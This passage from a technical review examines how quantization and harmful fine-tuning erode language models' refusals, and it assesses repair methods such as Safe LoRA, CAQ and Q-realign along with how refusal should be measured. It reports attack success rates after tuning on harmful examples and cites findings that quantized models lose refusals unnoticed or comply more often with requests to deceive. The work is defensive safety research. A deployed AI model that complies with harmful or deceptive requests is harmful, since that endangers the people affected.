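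The loss in task performance is harder to judge. On the quantized model, ROUGE-1 falls by 0.32 points with Safe LoRA and 1.51 with SPLoRA. But at full precision, Safe LoRA scores about 4 points higher than ordinary LoRA, although it only removes part of what the adapter learned. If scores can move that much for no clear reason, a drop of 1.5 points is weak evidence that the method hurts the task.

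The most important missing number is the ROUGE-1 score of the untuned quantized model. Safe LoRA's ASR is far lower here than the 8.79% that Hsu and colleagues measured on a similar mixture, which could mean that Le's version replaced the updates in many more layers. At the extreme, it would have removed nearly the whole adapter, leaving roughly the original model. An untuned score much lower than Safe LoRA's would rule this out. Tuning added about 16 points in Hsu and colleagues' experiment, so the adapter in Le's test probably kept much of what it had learned, but we can't confirm this without the untuned score.

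Le's report is three pages long and covers one model. It discusses 4-bit GPTQ but doesn't give the tested model's bit-width or the number of layers each method changed. It lists SaLoRA among the tested methods but includes no results for it. The table covers only the mixture with harmful examples, so it doesn't show what happens to a quantized model after training on clean task data, which is the case most developers face.

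### A safety subspace from unrounded weights

Le computed the projection from the unquantized chat and base models. He suspects the resulting subspace may fit a heavily rounded model poorly, and proposes rebuilding the subspace from the 4-bit weights after converting them back to floating point.

The two-weight example suggests that this would often be worse. On a grid with a step of 0.1, the chat weights (0.53, 0.34) and the base weights (0.50, 0.30) both round to (0.5, 0.3), so their difference is zero and there is no direction to project onto. In a full matrix, some weights would be close enough to a rounding boundary that their chat and base values would round to different levels. The difference would then be zero for many weights and a full step for some, so it would poorly represent the many small changes that safety training made.

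Using the unrounded weights is therefore reasonable, and it doesn't require much hardware. The two 7-billion-weight models take about 28 GB of disk space at 16 bits, but Hsu and colleagues load the alignment matrices onto the graphics card one layer at a time, so the matrices don't all have to fit in its memory at once. A developer who received only the quantized model would have to find the originals.

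Projection has another drawback that doesn't arise at full precision. Part of a QLoRA adapter's update may correct for rounding error, and nothing ensures that this part lies in the safety subspace. Replacing or deleting the update discards this correction along with the harmful part. The problem is worse with LoftQ, whose adapter starts as an approximation of the rounding error, so the developer should project only the change since the start of training.

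These methods also can't restore refusal that rounding had already removed. If the projection discards everything the adapter learned, the result is the quantized model before tuning, with whatever refusal it had.

### ExSQF: correcting the start and the path

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* presents Explicit-Safety Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning (ExSQF). The method is meant to correct both effects that the paper attributes to rounding error, the initial shift away from safe behaviour and the distorted path that tuning then takes.

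In the two-weight example, an extreme case of the initial shift, rounding turns the chat weights (0.53, 0.34) into (0.5, 0.3). These are the base model's weights, so quantization alone has undone the safety training. Real layers won't lose all of it, but the example shows why refusal could be more fragile than ordinary knowledge. If safety training moved a weight by less than half a step, the chat and base versions of that weight have a good chance of rounding to the same value.

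The distorted path can be sketched with a little calculus. Let $E$ be the rounding error, so that the quantized weights are $W + E$. At each step, the trainer computes the gradient at the rounded weights instead of the original ones. For a small error,

$$\nabla L(W + E + AB) \approx \nabla L(W + AB) + HE,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The term $HE$ pushes every step slightly off the path that full-precision training would take, and the deviations can add up over thousands of steps. This sketch doesn't show that they weaken refusal, since a random deviation could just as easily strengthen it. A convincing argument has to explain why the error pushes in the harmful direction more often than not.

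ExSQF deals with the initial shift by setting the adapter's starting point, using the rounding error and a projection based on a safety matrix. One natural way to do this would be to project the error onto the safety subspace and start the adapter from the result. In the example, the correction for the rounding error is (0.03, 0.04), which lies entirely along $V$, so the adapter would restore the chat weights exactly. LoftQ would do the same here because the example is so small. In a full matrix, a low-rank adapter can correct only part of the error. LoftQ uses that limited capacity to correct the largest errors, while a safety projection would use it to correct the errors that matter most for refusal.

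ExSQF corrects the deviations in the distorted path with a refinement after training, but the paper's abstract doesn't specify how this works. The abstract claims that ExSQF preserves task performance and achieves state-of-the-art safety recovery, outperforming even an existing safety-aware method for full-precision models. It gives no bit-widths, model names, attack success rates, task scores or training compute, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

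### Whether rounding makes tuning more harmful

The ExSQF abstract describes quantized models as substantially more vulnerable to tuning than full-precision ones. Le's table seems to show the opposite. After ordinary LoRA, the quantized model's ASR was 83.65%, compared with 89.42% for the full-precision model.

The 5.8-point gap amounts to 30 answers out of 520. With that many prompts, chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than about 4 points, so these two tuned models probably do differ. The difference may not hold for rounded and unrounded models in general, because the table appears to show a single training run for each, and another run could come out differently. GPT-4 also rated the answers as almost equally harmful, at 4.80 and 4.82.

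Training settings can easily produce larger gaps than this. Three papers trained full-precision Llama-2-7B-Chat with ordinary LoRA on what is nominally the same mixture of 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples:

| Experiment | ROUGE-1 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ao and colleagues | 31.04 | 25.32% |
| Hsu and colleagues | 50.66 | 45.45% |
| Le | 41.23 | 89.42% |

Without quantization, the ASRs differ by 64 points. Some of this difference comes from scoring, since Le used HarmBench and the others searched the answers for refusal phrases. Hsu and colleagues put adapters on two matrices in each attention layer and used batches of 5, while Ao and colleagues used four matrices and batches of 8. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps cause much of the safety loss that researchers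 blame on fine-tuning itself. Le's quantized model also learned to summarize better than the full-precision one, which suggests that the same settings may not have suited both.

Le's test could also hardly have shown a difference between the two models, because a hundred harmful examples eliminated most of the refusal in both. In Chen and colleagues' stress tests, the gaps between low-bit and 16-bit models were smaller after 100 harmful examples than after 10. Both findings could be right if quantized models are more vulnerable mainly when harmful data are scarce.

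Le's results are better evidence against a large initial shift. SPLoRA only deletes parts of the adapter, so it can't repair damage from rounding, yet the quantized model answered none of the harmful requests afterwards. The rest of the adapter was trained on harmful examples, so it is unlikely to have added refusals. GPTQ therefore seems to have left this model's refusals almost intact on these prompts, though a harder test might reveal damage.

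Where quantized models lose more refusal, rounding error may not be the cause, because the low-bit and 16-bit runs may also differ in their training settings. A direct test would add random noise of the same size as the rounding error to a 16-bit model, then tune it and the quantized model with identical settings. Each model would need several runs and an ASR measurement before tuning, and the amounts of harmful data should be small enough that tuning does not remove refusal entirely. If the noisy model lost as much refusal as the quantized one, and both lost more than an unmodified 16-bit model, the size of the error would be enough to explain the vulnerability. If only the quantized model lost more, the cause would have to be specific to rounding or to the way the software trains on rounded weights.

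## CAQ and Q-realign: adding a safety loss to the quantizer

A quantizer has settings, such as its scales, that affect the rounding errors it introduces. Ordinary post-training quantization (PTQ) looks for settings that keep the model's outputs close to the original's. CAQ and Q-realign add a safety term to that search, without training the model's weights. CAQ tries to preserve a chat model's refusals while quantizing it to 4 bits. Q-realign uses quantization to restore refusals that a model lost during task tuning.

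### Settings that matter only after rounding

Many recent quantizers rescale or rotate the numbers in a layer before rounding them. For any invertible matrix $T$,

$$XW = (XT)(T^{-1}W),$$

so the change makes no difference to an unrounded model. It can make a large difference to a rounded one. Take a layer with two activations, 10 and 0.6, and two weights, 0.1 and 0.7, and round everything to 4 bits. The transformation here divides the first activation by 10 and multiplies the first weight by 10.

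| | Activations | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 10 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.7 | 1.42 |
| Rounded directly | 10 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Rescaled, then rounded | 1 and 0.571 | 1 and 0.714 | 1.41 |

Gradient descent can find such a transformation, but only if training simulates the rounding. Suppose a number $t$ divides the activation $x$ and multiplies the weight $w$, and rounding adds errors $e_x$ and $e_w$ to the results. With the straight-through estimator (STE), the gradient of the layer's output with respect to $t$ is

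$$w\,e_x - \frac{x}{t^2}\,e_w,$$

plus a similar term that passes through the grid's scale. Every part contains a rounding error. Without rounding, the gradient is zero and there is nothing to learn.

This needs much less memory than full quantization-aware training (QAT) because it trains far fewer numbers. CAQ builds on OSTQuant, a PTQ method that learns rotations and scales. For a 7-billion-weight Llama model, OSTQuant's largest learned parts are one 4,096-by-4,096 rotation matrix and a 128-by-128 matrix for each attention head. Together they hold about 34 million numbers, or 0.5% of the model, so their gradients and optimizer state take less than 1 GB. After training, the software multiplies the learned matrices into the weights, so the finished model runs as fast as any other with the same bit-width.

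Quantizers can also learn how to round. *FAAR* (2026), which has no safety objective, trains a variable between 0 and 1 for each weight to determine how that weight rounds in NVFP4. It trains one layer at a time, then adjusts the whole model to match the 16-bit original. The second stage could include a safety term, although one variable per weight would take much more memory than CAQ's matrices.

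### CAQ's contrastive loss

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) first called their method Alignment-Aware Quantization (AAQ), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*. They later renamed it Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ) and retitled the paper *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. The method compares the tuned chat model, the base model it was tuned from, and the quantized model.

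Let $p_{\text{tuned}}$, $p_{\text{base}}$ and $q$ be the probabilities that these three models give to each possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

CAQ rewards closeness to the tuned model and distance from the base model:

$$L = \text{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,q) - \alpha\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,q).$$

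Expanding the logarithms and collecting everything that doesn't depend on $q$ into a constant gives

$$L = -\sum_y \big[p_{\text{tuned}}(y) - \alpha\,p_{\text{base}}(y)\big]\log q(y) + \text{constant}.$$

Training raises the probability of tokens for which the bracket is positive and lowers it where the bracket is negative.

Suppose a harmful request has only two possible first words, "Sorry" and "Sure". The tuned model outputs "Sorry" 90% of the time and the base model 30%. Rounding reduces the tuned model's 90% to 60%. The table gives the loss at $\alpha = 0.75$, the value Wee and colleagues use.

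| Quantized model's probability of "Sorry" | Divergence from tuned model | Divergence from base model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.226 | 0.184 | 0.088 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.033 | −0.774 |
| 99% | 0.144 | 2.616 | −1.817 |
| 99.9% | 0.367 | 4.225 | −2.802 |

Training first moves the quantized model back towards 90%, as intended, but the loss keeps falling beyond that point. The bracket for "Sure" is $0.1 - 0.75 \times 0.7 = -0.425$, so the loss has no minimum and training would push the probability of "Sure" to zero. In this example, a minimum exists only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.14. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the minimum is at 96.7%, still above the tuned model's 90%.

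Wee and colleagues claim that, at $\alpha = 1$, the loss is lowest exactly when the quantized model matches the tuned one. The example contradicts this. At $\alpha = 1$, the loss falls from −1.033 to −2.471 when the quantized model outputs "Sorry" 99% of the time instead of 90%. In practice, CAQ probably avoids this problem because its transformations can only change the rounding errors, so they can't change the model much.

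The full method also computes each KL term over only 500 tokens. The first term uses the tokens to which the tuned model gives the highest probability, and the second uses those whose probabilities differ most between the tuned and base models. CAQ rescales the probabilities within each set so that they add up to 1. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the two models give most of them nearly the same probability, so including them all would mostly add noise.

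Wee and colleagues train the transformations on 128 samples of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and then round the weights with GPTQ. Their pseudocode applies the quantizer only after the last update. If the code worked this way, training would accomplish nothing, because the transformations cancel out in an unrounded model. Their actual code presumably simulates rounding during training.

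Wee and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible, although CAQ also has to run the base model on the calibration text.

### CAQ's results at W4A4

Wee and colleagues tested CAQ at W4A4, a harder setting than the W4A16 used in most refusal experiments. They measured safety with SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions on topics such as illegal activities, mental health and privacy. The general score is an average over 11 question-answering tasks. Higher is better for both scores.

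| Model | Safety: 16-bit | OSTQuant | CAQ | General: 16-bit | OSTQuant | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.7 | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 64.4 | 63.3 | 62.9 |

For each of the four models, CAQ has the best safety score among the 4-bit versions, but its gain is large only on Llama 3.1, where it recovers about half of the 5.1 points that OSTQuant loses. With this many questions, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the 0.3-point gain on Qwen could easily be chance. The original Llama-2-13B and its OSTQuant and CAQ versions all score between 55 and 56.

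Most of the safety gain comes from OSTQuant's transformations. GPTQ alone scores 36.6 on safety for Llama 3.1 and does nearly as badly on the general tasks. OSTQuant raises the safety score by 20.9 points, and the contrastive loss adds another 2.6.

CAQ's general score is lower than OSTQuant's on three of the four models in the table, although Wee and colleagues write that CAQ doesn't compromise general ability. On Llama-2-7B, its general score is 1.1 points lower and its safety score is 0.8 points higher. The biggest single drop, from 49.6% to 43.2% accuracy, is on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

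The more serious limitation is that SafetyBench doesn't test refusal. A model could pick the safest of four answers and still write instructions for a weapon when asked. Wee and colleagues report attack success rates (ASRs) on AdvBench only in a chart for Qwen2-7B, where CAQ does better than the other quantizers on both ASR and SafetyBench. That is encouraging, but the largest SafetyBench gain was on a different model.

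### Which part of the loss matters

Wee and colleagues tried four losses on Llama 3.1 with the same transformations. Lower perplexity is better, and higher is better for the other two scores.

| Loss | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8.37 | 62.2% | 57.2 |
| KL to the tuned model, all tokens | 8.28 | 62.3% | 58.0 |
| KL to the tuned model, likeliest tokens | 8.29 | 62.8% | 57.5 |
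| CAQ | 8.41 | 62.7% | 60.1 |

Minimizing squared error gave the smallest error but also the lowest safety score. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) tested refusal directly and found a related result. In 7 of 11 tests with AWQ or GPTQ, answer quality looked acceptable even though the refusal rate had fallen by roughly 12 to 68 percentage points.

Choosing tokens by how much the two models differ also makes training much more stable:

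| $\alpha$ | Perplexity, all tokens | SafetyBench, all tokens | Perplexity, CAQ | SafetyBench, CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.35 | 58.4 | 8.28 | 58.6 |
| 0.20 | 8.42 | 58.5 | 8.31 | 58.7 |
| 0.50 | 8.86 | 59.1 | 8.40 | 58.1 |
| 0.75 | 10.68 | 59.7 | 8.41 | 60.1 |
| 1.00 | 69,031 | 55.7 | 8.43 | 59.0 |

The explosion at $\alpha = 1$ is expected from a loss with no minimum. The filter prevents it in these runs but doesn't guarantee that the filtered loss has a minimum.

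CAQ's safety scores don't rise steadily with $\alpha$ or with the number of tokens in the contrastive term. CAQ scored 57.0 with 5 tokens, 58.4 with 10, 57.4 with 50 and 60.1 with 500, compared with 57.5 when Wee and colleagues left the term out. They use the best-scoring setting in both experiments, and they appear to have chosen it using the benchmark they report. The 2.6-point advantage may therefore be slightly overstated.

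### When the base model is missing or too different

CAQ needs the base model's probabilities, but some developers release only the chat model. Without a base model, the contrastive term disappears and CAQ becomes ordinary OSTQuant, which scored 57.5 on Llama 3.1. Wee and colleagues suggest generating artificial contrasts from the chat model alone, but they haven't tested this. A developer might also fine-tune a copy of the chat model to stop refusing and use that copy in place of the base. The two models would then differ mainly in refusal, but the developer would have to train an unsafe model.

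Even when a base model is available, its differences from the chat model are an imprecise guide to refusal, because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, format its answers and stop at the right point. For example, the base version of Llama-2-7B scored 32.8% on a common-sense test, while the chat version scored 58.6%. The contrastive term doesn't separate refusal from these other changes. It exaggerates whatever differs most on the calibration text, which comes from Wikipedia and contains few requests that a model should refuse.

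CAQ raises Mistral-7B's SafetyBench score by 0.7 points, although Wee and colleagues note that the model's developers released it without explicit safety tuning. If the gain is real, it probably comes from general instruction-following and not from refusal. Adding harmful requests to the calibration text would be a simple way to aim the loss more directly at refusal, but CAQ would lose the advantage of needing no safety data.

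CAQ also assumes that the tuned model is safe. If tuning a chat model on a company's own data has weakened its refusals, the loss pulls the quantized model towards that weaker behavior.

### CAQ's objections to Q-resafe

Wee and colleagues present CAQ as an alternative to Q-resafe, which they criticize for needing extra curated data and for using weight-only, mixed-precision quantization. The Q-resafe paper only partly supports these criticisms.

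Q-resafe does have to build a training set, so the objection about data is fair in that sense, but "curated" is too strong a word. Chen and colleagues take prompts from an ordinary calibration dataset, which needs no written answers or preference labels. The GPT-generated pairs in the paper's appendix are closer to curation, but the main experiments don't use them.

Q-resafe is a weight-only method. It rounds the weights and the patch, and none of its experiments round activations to 4 bits. CAQ's W4A4 results therefore cover a setting in which Q-resafe has not been tested.

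The mixed-precision objection applies only to the AWQ version of Q-resafe, which keeps the important weights at 16 bits. The main version rounds its patch to the quantized model's low-bit format.

### How tuning blurs harmful and harmless prompts

Q-realign deals with the situation that CAQ can't handle, a chat model whose refusals have already weakened during task tuning. *Q-realign* first examines what tuning does to the model's activations. The researchers average a layer's activations over all the tokens in a prompt, so that each prompt becomes one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then compare harmful and harmless prompts using the ratio

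$$S = \frac{\text{distance between the centres of the two groups}}{\text{average distance of a prompt from its own group's centre}}.$$

If the centres are 4 units apart and a typical prompt lies 1 unit from its centre, the ratio is 4. If tuning moves the centres to 3 units apart and a typical prompt to 1.5 units from its centre, the ratio falls to 2. The original chat model has high ratios in its middle and later layers. Tuning lowers them in most layers, and lowers them further when the tuning data contain more harmful examples.

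The researchers also skip the remaining layers and generate text directly from a middle layer's activations. In this test, the original model refuses nearly every harmful prompt from about layer 20 onwards. After tuning with a larger share of harmful examples, fewer than 20% of the answers are refusals even at layer 30. The researchers detect refusals by searching for key phrases, including "legally", "creativity" and "awesome coffee", which could also appear in a harmful answer. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but the fall from nearly all to under 20% is too large for a few such phrases to explain.

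Separation and refusal decline together in these experiments, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other. The method's classifiers use harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from BeaverTails, so some of the measured separation could reflect differences in topic or writing style.

### Q-realign's joint objective

Q-realign tries to restore the separation in three steps:

1. For each layer of the original chat model, the trainer fits a sparse logistic regression, a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary between the activations of harmful and harmless prompts. It computes a score $z = v \cdot h + b$, where $h$ holds the activations, $v$ and $b$ are learned, and a positive score means harmful. Fitting the classifiers takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and developers can reuse them for any model tuned from the same original.
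2. The trainer runs the tuned model on 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. No written refusals are needed.
3. Working through the model layer by layer, the trainer adjusts the quantizer's settings to minimize

$$(1-y)\,\lVert Wh - \hat{W}\hat{h}\rVert^2 + y\,\lambda \log\big(1 + e^{-\hat{z}}\big).$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and hats mark quantized values. On harmless prompts, the loss keeps the layer's output close to what it was before rounding. On harmful prompts, it does not use the original output and instead pushes the activations further into the harmful side of the boundary. Without $\lambda$, the harmful-prompt loss is 2.13 at a score of −2, 0.69 at the boundary and 0.05 at a score of 3, so it has little further effect once a prompt is clearly on the harmful side.

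This loss does not directly reward refusals. The method relies on the later layers still turning clearly harmful activations into refusals, as they did before tuning.

Q-realign takes its quantizer from OmniQuant, a PTQ method that learns smoothing factors and clipping limits. Smoothing factors shift quantization difficulty between activations and weights, like the factor of 10 in the earlier example. Clipping limits set the largest weight the grid can represent, so lowering them shrinks the largest weights. An ordinary 8-bit quantizer changes the model very little, so it would preserve most of the harmful behaviour. Q-realign has to introduce errors deliberately on harmful prompts, and clipping probably lets it make those errors large enough.

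The ASR depends on the mix of the two kinds of prompt in the calibration set. By default, 75% of the prompts are harmful, and the tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat has an ASR of 8.65%. With 50% harmful prompts, the ASR rises to 15.77% while task accuracy stays about the same. With only harmful prompts, the ASR is extremely low because the model writes incoherent text.

### Results on tuned models at 8 bits

The main experiments use W8A8. The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, replacing between 0% and 20% of the data with harmful examples. They then tested the model on AdvBench prompts and used a trained classifier to judge its responses. Accuracy is the MMLU score averaged over five proportions of harmful data.

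| Method | ASR, clean data | ASR, 5% harmful | ASR, 10% harmful | ASR, 20% harmful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 3.07% | 40.38% | 44.23% | 50.96% | 47.88% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.50% | 36.73% | 34.03% | 40.96% | 46.74% |
| Panacea | 2.10% | 12.88% | 21.35% | 41.35% | 47.48% |
| Lisa | 1.70% | 10.96% | 16.92% | 23.27% | 47.72% |
| PTST | 0.96% | 11.53% | 15.00% | 19.61% | 47.20% |
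| Q-realign | 0.77% | 7.88% | 8.65% | 10.97% | 47.19% |

Lisa balances the task against safety during tuning, and Panacea adds a weight perturbation meant to preserve refusal. PTST tunes the model without a safety prompt and adds one at inference. Q-realign achieves the lowest ASRs while also compressing the model, whereas the researchers describe all the competing methods as running in floating point.

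Q-realign's advantage grows with the share of harmful data. When 20% of the data is harmful, its ASR is a little over half that of PTST, the next best method. Q-realign doesn't fully restore safety, since the chat model answered none of the harmful prompts before tuning. Safe LoRA does surprisingly badly here. Hsu and colleagues used it to cut the ASR to 8.79% on their own mixture of dialogues and harmful examples, so a different threshold might have made it a stronger baseline.

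Q-realign also works on other tasks and models. In each of these tests, 10% of the tuning data were harmful.

| Model and task | ASR, ordinary tuning | ASR, Q-realign | Accuracy, ordinary tuning | Accuracy, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment (SST-2) | 56.54% | 12.69% | 94.09% | 92.98% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics (GSM8K) | 21.53% | 3.46% | 27.27% | 26.58% |
| Gemma2-9B, Alpaca | 67.11% | 4.02% | 68.78% | 66.47% |
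| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 60.38% | 5.78% | 74.29% | 72.79% |

Accuracy falls by 0.7 to 2.3 points, which is small compared with the improvement in refusal. None of these tests measures over-refusal, which seems a real risk for this method. The same settings apply to every prompt, so pushing harmful prompts across a boundary could also push harmless ones that resemble them across it. Only the 50 harmless calibration prompts counteract this, and because they are ordinary instructions, they probably include few borderline requests.

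### Forty minutes on an RTX 4090

Q-realign's best-known claim is that it recovers the safety of a fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model within about 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. This is plausible because the trainer works on one layer at a time, so it needs only 7.0 GB for a 7-billion-weight model and 8.1 GB for a 9-billion-weight one. The researchers say the same card can handle models of up to 30 billion weights.

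On a slower A6000, Q-realign took 1.4 GPU-hours for the smaller model. Lisa added 2.2 hours to the 14.5 that ordinary tuning took, and Panacea added 33.8. The researchers say Q-realign takes the least GPU time, but PTST adds none, since it only changes the prompts. However, a developer who already planned to quantize would spend part of the 1.4 hours anyway, and Q-realign doesn't require repeating the tuning.

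"Recovers" also overstates the result when the tuning data contain many harmful examples. With 10% harmful examples, the ASR falls from 44.23% to 8.65%, which removes about 80% of the increase, but the model still answers roughly one harmful request in twelve.

### Q-realign at 4 bits

The 40-minute claim and the comparisons with other methods provide little evidence about 4-bit models, because the researchers tested lower bit-widths only in a small additional experiment with Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the tuning data, 10% of the examples were harmful.

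| Bit-width | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning, no quantization | 44.23% | 48.30% |
| W8A8 | 8.65% | 47.77% |
| W4A16 | 13.63% | 45.36% |
| W4A4 | 2.88% | 28.36% |

At W4A16, Q-realign still removes more than two-thirds of the harmful answers, but accuracy falls by about 3 points. Any 4-bit quantizer would cause some of that drop. The lowest ASR, at W4A4, is meaningless because the model's answers have become incoherent and its accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

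The researchers suggest that a better quantizer, such as SpinQuant or FlatQuant, could make the method work at W4A4. OSTQuant is another candidate, since Wee and colleagues used it to quantize Llama-2-7B to W4A4 while losing only about 2 points on general tasks. However, its transformations may not move harmful prompts far enough to restore refusal, because rotations and scales can't shrink the largest weights as clipping does.

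## How to test whether refusal has been restored

To claim that a method restores refusal, researchers have to show that the repaired model refuses more harmful requests than the quantized model did before the repair, and about as many as the full-precision original, while refusing hardly any more harmless ones. They also have to show that the safety training caused the change. Several audits from 2026 show how easily such measurements go wrong, but they all tested ordinary quantized models, so applying their findings to repaired models requires some inference.

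### Good answers from models that stopped refusing

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Sahil Kadadekar asked whether good general quality can stand in for a safety test. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The formats are AWQ, GPTQ and several bit-widths of GGUF, a file format many people use to run models on their own computers. For each combination, Kadadekar measured refusal directly and measured quality with a coherence score, BERTScore and ROUGE-L. The last two compare answers with reference texts.

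A combination counted as a "hidden danger" if quality rose or fell by at most 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine combinations met this definition, including the seven AWQ and GPTQ cases mentioned earlier. The table shows five of them.

| Model and format | BERTScore change | Refusal change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
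| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A stricter quality threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair, better quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others.

The evidence is weaker for one of the nine cases, a 3-bit GGUF version of Llama-3.2-1B. Its refusal fell by 13.6 points on the main measure, but when a language model judged the answers, no 3-bit GGUF version changed by more than 8.2 points, which is below the 10-point threshold. The largest AWQ and GPTQ changes were still above 50 points with that judge.

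A paper that tests a repaired model only with perplexity or MT-Bench provides no evidence about refusal. Q-resafe's patched models scored higher on MT-Bench than their originals, but only the attack success rate (ASR) shows whether they refuse.

Measurements inside the model aren't a reliable shortcut either. In Kadadekar's tests, the direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal was nearly the same before and after quantization, even in models that had stopped refusing. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model recognizes danger before it starts to answer, but they note that it can recognize danger and still give a harmful answer.

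### Rounding compared with other errors of the same size

Any large enough change to a model's weights might alter its refusals. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested whether the effect of 4-bit rounding depends on the particular errors it introduces or only on their size.

The method starts with the rounding error, $E = Q(W) - W$, and builds 16-bit models with altered versions of it. The four weights from the first example, 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and −0.04, show how this works:

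| Version | Errors added | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | 0, 0.03, −0.02, 0.04 | 0.7, −0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| Mirror image | 0, −0.03, 0.02, −0.04 | 0.7, −0.36, 0.14, −0.08 |
| Shuffled | 0.04, 0, 0.03, −0.02 | 0.74, −0.33, 0.15, −0.06 |
| Half size | 0, 0.015, −0.01, 0.02 | 0.7, −0.315, 0.11, −0.02 |

Kaya made three shuffled versions of each model and three with random bell-curve noise of the same total size as the rounding error.

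The experiment used two tests in which 4-bit rounding had changed a model's behaviour. Qwen2.5-3B received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer already written. Llama-3.2-3B received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote its answers from the beginning. The table shows the change in the percentage of harmful answers from the 16-bit original, in percentage points.

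| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, answer already started | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Rounding made Qwen more likely to continue a harmful answer and Llama less likely to comply with a jailbreak. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, while reversing the real errors appeared to reverse their effect. Each reversed result could be due to chance on its own, but the effect changed steadily as the errors went from reversed to doubled, which makes the overall pattern convincing. The direction of the change therefore depends on the specific rounding errors, so two 4-bit versions of one model can behave differently. A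 third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either test.

The half-size version of Llama also shows that refusal can change even when perplexity barely does. Its perplexity on the original model's harmless answers rose by only about 0.5%, but its jailbreak compliance rate fell by 5.8 percentage points.

Although the six random versions averaged close to zero, individual ones moved Llama by anywhere from −7.3 to +6.5 points. A safety patch also changes the weights. If a patch lowers the attack success rate by 5 points, one training run isn't enough to show whether the safety training worked or the weight change lowered the rate by chance.

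Researchers could shuffle the patch's weight changes within each block and measure refusal again, repeating this with several different shuffles. If only the original patch increases refusal, its size alone can't explain the improvement. They should also train a second patch with the same settings on data without refusals, to separate the effect of the safety data from the effect of further training. Chen and colleagues' experiments include neither a random choice of weights nor a full-precision model tuned on harmless data.

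Random weight changes are unlikely to explain a fall in ASR from 42% to 2%, so the shuffled control matters more when the improvement is only a few points.

### Uneven losses in Qwen3-4B

Refusing dangerous requests is only one part of safety training. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested several parts on Qwen3-4B, with about 300 items per test. Lower is better in the first two rows of the table.

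| Test | 16-bit | AWQ | 4-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complied with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Accuracy on social-bias questions | 42.0% | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| Truthfulness | 51.5% | 50.3% | 51.9% |
| Success on ordinary user requests | 66.0% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

At this sample size, two results near 50% can differ by about 8 points by chance, so the 11-point rise in deception is fairly strong evidence of a change. The 3-point drop on bias questions and the 4.3-point rise in unsafe answers could both be due to chance, although Agnihotri and colleagues list bias among the things that can degrade.

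Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that deception suffers more because its test cases are subtler and sometimes morally grey. Most repairs are tested on obviously harmful requests, so a repair could restore refusals on AdvBench without fixing the loss on deception.

### Refusal phrases and trained judges

The easiest way to count refusals is to search answers for phrases such as "I cannot". Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared the results of this method with labels from two people. They tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights on the 520 AdvBench instructions.

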